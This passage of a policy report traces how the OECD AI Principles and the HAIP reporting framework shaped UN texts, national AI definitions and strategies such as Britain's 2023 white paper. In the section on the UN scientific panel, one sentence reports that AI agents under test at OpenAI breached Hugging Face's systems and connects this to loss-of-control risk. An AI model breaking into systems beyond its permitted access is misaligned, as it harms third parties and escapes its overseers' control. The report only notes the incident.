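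The study also found benefits, mostly inside the companies, where filling in the questionnaire can help staff find gaps, agree on who is responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. This is plausible, but the evidence is largely what participants reported, and none of the three studies compared companies that filed reports with similar ones that did not. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework's design had submitted a report, which suggests that not all of them thought it was worth the effort.

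### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now concentrate on the questions relevant to their role (OECD, 2026). Several questions combine tick-boxes with space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The OECD also added questions on agents and simplified the form for small firms. In its guidance for the pilot, it estimated that the form would take three to four hours to complete.

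Four months earlier, Bogen and colleagues had recommended differentiated questions and a mix of structured and open ones. Companies had also told the OECD directly that they were unsure which perspective to write from, so the study was probably not the only reason for the changes. Verification has changed much less. Bogen and colleagues had suggested that companies disclose which parts of a report outsiders had audited, who the auditors were and what they found, but the OECD still publishes reports without reviewing their content.

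More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to use the new version. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from November 2026, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September. The register shows that 11 of these came from organisations that were not on the list of pledges, and that only about 20 of the 55 that had pledged had filed by late November. Amazon, Capgemini and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. They can still be included in the OECD's next analysis, which will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

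Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and very probably Google filed under version 2.0, as did Canada's Cohere. Meta and xAI have not filed under either version. No Chinese developer has filed, and none based in China could, because the country meets none of the three eligibility conditions. The filings therefore do not cover the companies behind the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

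Whether an organization files a report seems to depend partly on which government is promoting the scheme. In 2025, nine of the 25 reports came from Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, nine of the 31 reports were French. Governments have been more willing to sign up than companies. By January 2026 the HAIP Friends Group, whose members support the process but do not have to file anything, had 57 countries and one region, more than have adhered to the OECD Recommendation.

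The most useful figures so far come from the new questions on AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen describe how they cover agents when managing risk across the lifecycle. Only eight assess the whole setup around a model, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. These are the companies' own unverified accounts, and organisations that volunteer to report may well be more careful than the rest. Companies also had little reason to understate what they do, so the low figure for whole-setup assessment is more informative than the high figure for identifying risks.

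### Overlap with EU duties

The framework's value to companies that must also comply with EU law depends on how much work it duplicates. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questions in version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the questions refer to matters the EU regime covers, and that 58 per cent of these, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially with it.

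A company that has prepared evidence for EU regulators can reuse much of it in a public HAIP report. It cannot rely on that report to show compliance with EU rules, because the OECD warns that participation does not amount to compliance with any other framework. CeSIA measured only how similar the two texts are, so the overlap is not evidence that either influenced the other.

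## United Nations texts, national laws and national strategies

Most countries belong to neither the G7 nor the Council of Europe, so the United Nations is the main place where they negotiate about AI. None of the three main UN texts on AI mentions the OECD, although the earliest contains phrases that probably came from it.

### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO (2021) adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* two years after its member states asked for one. China and Russia took part in that decision as members, but the United States did not because it had left UNESCO in 2018. Like the OECD text, the Recommendation is voluntary and covers fairness, safety and security, transparency and explainability, and accountability.

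UNESCO declined to offer "one single definition of AI", on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. However, parts of its lengthy description of AI systems resemble the OECD's 2019 definition. UNESCO describes systems that produce outcomes "in material and virtual environments" and are "designed to operate with varying degrees of autonomy", while the OECD refers to "real or virtual environments" and "varying levels of autonomy". UNESCO also uses the OECD's term "AI actor" for anyone involved in a stage of the system's lifecycle.

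Another part of UNESCO's description came from the definition that the European Commission's expert group published in April 2019. Both list the same reasoning techniques in the same order (planning, scheduling, knowledge representation and reasoning, search, and optimisation). The drafters seem to have worked with both texts and credited neither. Their preamble mentions frameworks by "intergovernmental organizations" only in general terms.

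UNESCO's Recommendation asks for much more than the OECD Principles do. It adds 11 areas of policy action, including gender, culture and the environment. For example, it asks governments to set aside money for gender-related schemes and to study how voice assistants and automated translation affect endangered languages. It says AI should not be used where it would do disproportionate environmental harm, or for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should generally make life-and-death decisions. The OECD Principles do not rule out any use of AI. A city that tracked every resident by face recognition could argue that its safeguards were "appropriate" under the OECD Principles, but it would plainly contradict UNESCO's Recommendation.

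### The General Assembly and the Global Digital Compact

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a non-binding resolution on non-military AI. Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the United States led the drafting and that more than 120 other countries backed the resolution. The preamble takes note of UNESCO's Recommendation and of work by other UN bodies, but not of the OECD's work.

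The resolution's practical advice is much closer to the G7 Code of Conduct than to the OECD Principles. The Code calls on developers to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The resolution calls for the public to understand "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate civil use". Both call for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", such as watermarking, where technically feasible. The United States had helped to write the Code five months earlier and most likely brought its language into the resolution. The OECD Principles may have had some influence on the resolution through the Code, but not on watermarking, which did not come from the OECD's 2019 text.

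In September 2024 governments agreed on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a broader set of commitments on digital technology. It describes the lifecycle of digital technologies in 11 stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The March resolution lists the same 11 in the same order, so UN negotiators were evidently copying from earlier UN texts by then. The Compact's section on AI names UNESCO's Recommendation as a framework to take into account and again leaves out the OECD. The most likely reason is that every UN member can regard UNESCO's text as partly its own, while the OECD has only 38 members.

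### Who sets the terms

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) put numbers on that problem. The body, a group of experts formed in October 2023, looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles
- the G20 AI Principles
- the group drafting the Council of Europe's treaty
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
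- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

Seven countries, all of them G7 members, had taken part in every one. Another 118 had taken part in none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
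| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The total of 118 depends partly on the sample. Two of the seven initiatives come from the G7 and the G20, which countries cannot simply join. The advisory body also left out regional schemes and the UN's own texts, and it did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. A different sample would give a lower total, but it probably would not remove the gap between Europe and Africa. That gap supports the objection that a group of mostly rich countries writes the rules for everyone else.

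Defenders of the OECD can reply that its text, unlike most of the others, is open to non-members. Nine non-member governments have adhered to it, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, and others accepted much the same principles through the G20. The OECD also works with governments that have not adhered, including some in Southeast Asia, the subject of *From dialogue to delivery* (2026), a post on its AI policy site.

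This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that poorer countries can sign the text, but Egypt is still the only African Adherent. Most poorer countries did not help write the text, and they might well have written something different. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, organisers asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners what it should cover. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The OECD Principles treat skills and research funding mainly as something each government provides at home, whereas the UN texts repeatedly discuss help for countries that cannot afford to do so.

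China has used this discontent. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and presents as a partner for countries that want to build their own AI. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were sceptical, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had joined.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

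The UN now has two AI bodies, and the OECD has no formal role in either. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the annual Global Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country. The advisory body had recommended that the panel work in partnership with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The Assembly's resolution mentions neither organization and provides only that the panel may consult outside experts informally.

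The OECD has still contributed to the UN's work on AI. It commented on the advisory body's interim report in March 2024 and submitted ideas for the Dialogue in April 2026, when organisers received more than 1,500 written contributions. The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, refers to several OECD resources, including its monitor of AI incidents and its policy database, according to a list on the OECD's website (OECD, 2026). The OECD therefore influences the UN by supplying some of its evidence, but this is separate from the influence of the Principles, since the panel can cite OECD data without drawing on them.

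The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its findings there and deliberately made no policy recommendations. In September the panel issued a brief on how AI agents under test at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the brief, warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee control over more capable systems.

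The second Dialogue matters more for the OECD. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The General Assembly has told them to seek "common understandings on priority areas" among governments. Those negotiations are the next obvious opportunity for OECD wording to enter a UN text openly, and South Korea has been an Adherent since 2019. The Assembly will then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

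### Definitions in national law

Borrowing is easier to prove in national law, because a statute needs a definition and anyone can compare the wording.

| Text | Status | Closest OECD wording | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Law since January 2021 | 2019 definition, plus the experts' three steps | No mention of autonomy |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Voluntary guidance | 2019 definition | Adds "engineered"; drops "human-defined" |
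| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In effect from January 2026 | 2023 definition | No autonomy or adaptiveness |
| California Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In effect from January 2026 | 2023 definition | Adds "engineered"; no list of outputs |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In effect from January 2026 | Elements of both versions | Defines AI separately, by human abilities |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Fully in effect from September 2025 | None | Defines a technology, not a system |

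The American federal definition of AI, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), opens with the OECD's 2019 sentence almost unchanged, including "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A second sentence describes how AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models and use "model inference to formulate options for information or action". The OECD Council had cut this passage when it shortened the AIGO expert group's account, so the American clause must draw on the experts' longer version or on something that quoted it. The definition does not credit the OECD, but wording this close is better evidence of influence than a mention in a preamble.

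The definition has also lasted. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on it, as did the order President Trump signed in January 2025 to replace Biden's policy. Federal law therefore still contains the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD dropped in 2023. The federal government also uses an unrelated definition from a 2018 defence law, which predates the OECD's.

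The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was more open about its sources. NIST says in its AI risk management framework that it adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD Recommendation and an international technical standard, which is where the word "engineered" comes from. It also adopted the OECD's concept of AI actors. NIST dropped "human-defined" from the definition in January 2023, ten months before the OECD made the same correction.

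It is harder to tell which sources the US state laws drew on. The Texas act covers any machine-based system that "for any explicit or implicit objective, infers" how to generate outputs, which is recognisably the OECD's 2023 language. But a 2024 Colorado law had already used nearly the same sentence, and Texan legislators may have taken it from there. California's definition combines "engineered or machine-based", from NIST, with "varies in its level of autonomy", from the OECD, so its drafters had probably seen both, at least at second hand.

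South Korea's act defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. It separately defines an AI system, in terms much closer to the OECD's, as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real and virtual environments, with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability. The word "real" comes from the OECD's 2019 definition and "adaptability" from its 2023 revision, although single words are weaker evidence here than in an American statute because the text is translated from Korean. The government has promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

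Japan's act uses its own term, "AI-related technology", which roughly means technology that artificially reproduces human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. The act departs from the OECD definition even though the OECD had updated that definition partly with Japanese regulation in mind. A likely reason is that the act mostly requires the government to promote and plan for AI and contains no penalties, so it doesn't need to specify exactly which products it covers.

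### National strategies and how the OECD monitors them

A national AI strategy usually sets out spending plans and broad aims, so it rarely contains a sentence that can be compared directly with the OECD Principles. The OECD instead relies on entries from national contact points in its policy database, which now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. OECD analysts edit the entries, and the secretariat uses them for implementation reports that give examples under each of the ten principles. The 2024 report to the Council also drew on them.

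The size of the database is a poor measure of the Principles' influence, because the database covers AI policy in general. In May 2026, for example, a national contact point added UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An OECD analyst updated the entry six days later, which is reassuring because it means that somebody looks at what governments submit. But some instruments in the database owe the OECD little or nothing, so a larger total would not mean that more governments were following its advice.

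The OECD.AI Index has a similar limitation. It combines indicators of research, investment, innovation, talent, adoption and policy so that governments can compare countries. The OECD has published the method and plans an interactive version for around the end of 2026. The index is more useful for measuring how well a country's AI sector is doing than for explaining why. For example, a country could rise in the ranking because investors built data centres there, regardless of what its officials thought of the Recommendation.

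Caution is also warranted because governments have every incentive to report their successes, and the OECD is assessing a standard that it wrote and whose reputation it wants to protect. A bigger problem is that some national strategies predate the Principles. Canada and Finland launched AI strategies in 2017, and France and Germany followed in 2018. All four included public money for research, which the OECD later recommended. It would be more accurate to say that the OECD wrote down what these governments were already doing. Having to report in the OECD's categories might still influence how officials plan later strategies, but nobody seems to have tested this.

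The United Kingdom makes a useful test case because it has policies from both before and after 2019. Its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, with money for research and skills, fits the OECD's recommendations to governments and cannot have come from them. The white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the British government published in March 2023, is a different matter:

- Explicit citation: ministers wrote that their five principles built on the OECD's.
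- Shared wording: the OECD's "robustness, security and safety" became "safety, security and robustness", and "transparency and explainability" gained only the word "appropriate". Fairness and accountability are there too. The right to challenge a decision, which the OECD had placed under transparency, became a principle of its own. Inclusive growth did not make the list.
- Order in time: the OECD text came first by almost four years. The definition is another story. British officials had proposed "adaptiveness" as a defining feature of AI in July 2022, over a year before the OECD added the word, so on this point Britain may have influenced the OECD.
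- No likelier common source: Australia's ethics principles of 2019 already had a separate heading for contestability, which might explain the fifth British principle. They don't explain the reversed trio of safety, security and robustness.

The British principles almost certainly came in large part from the OECD. A government can borrow such principles without committing itself to much. The British white paper, for example, asked existing regulators to apply the five principles in their own fields and placed no new legal duties on companies.
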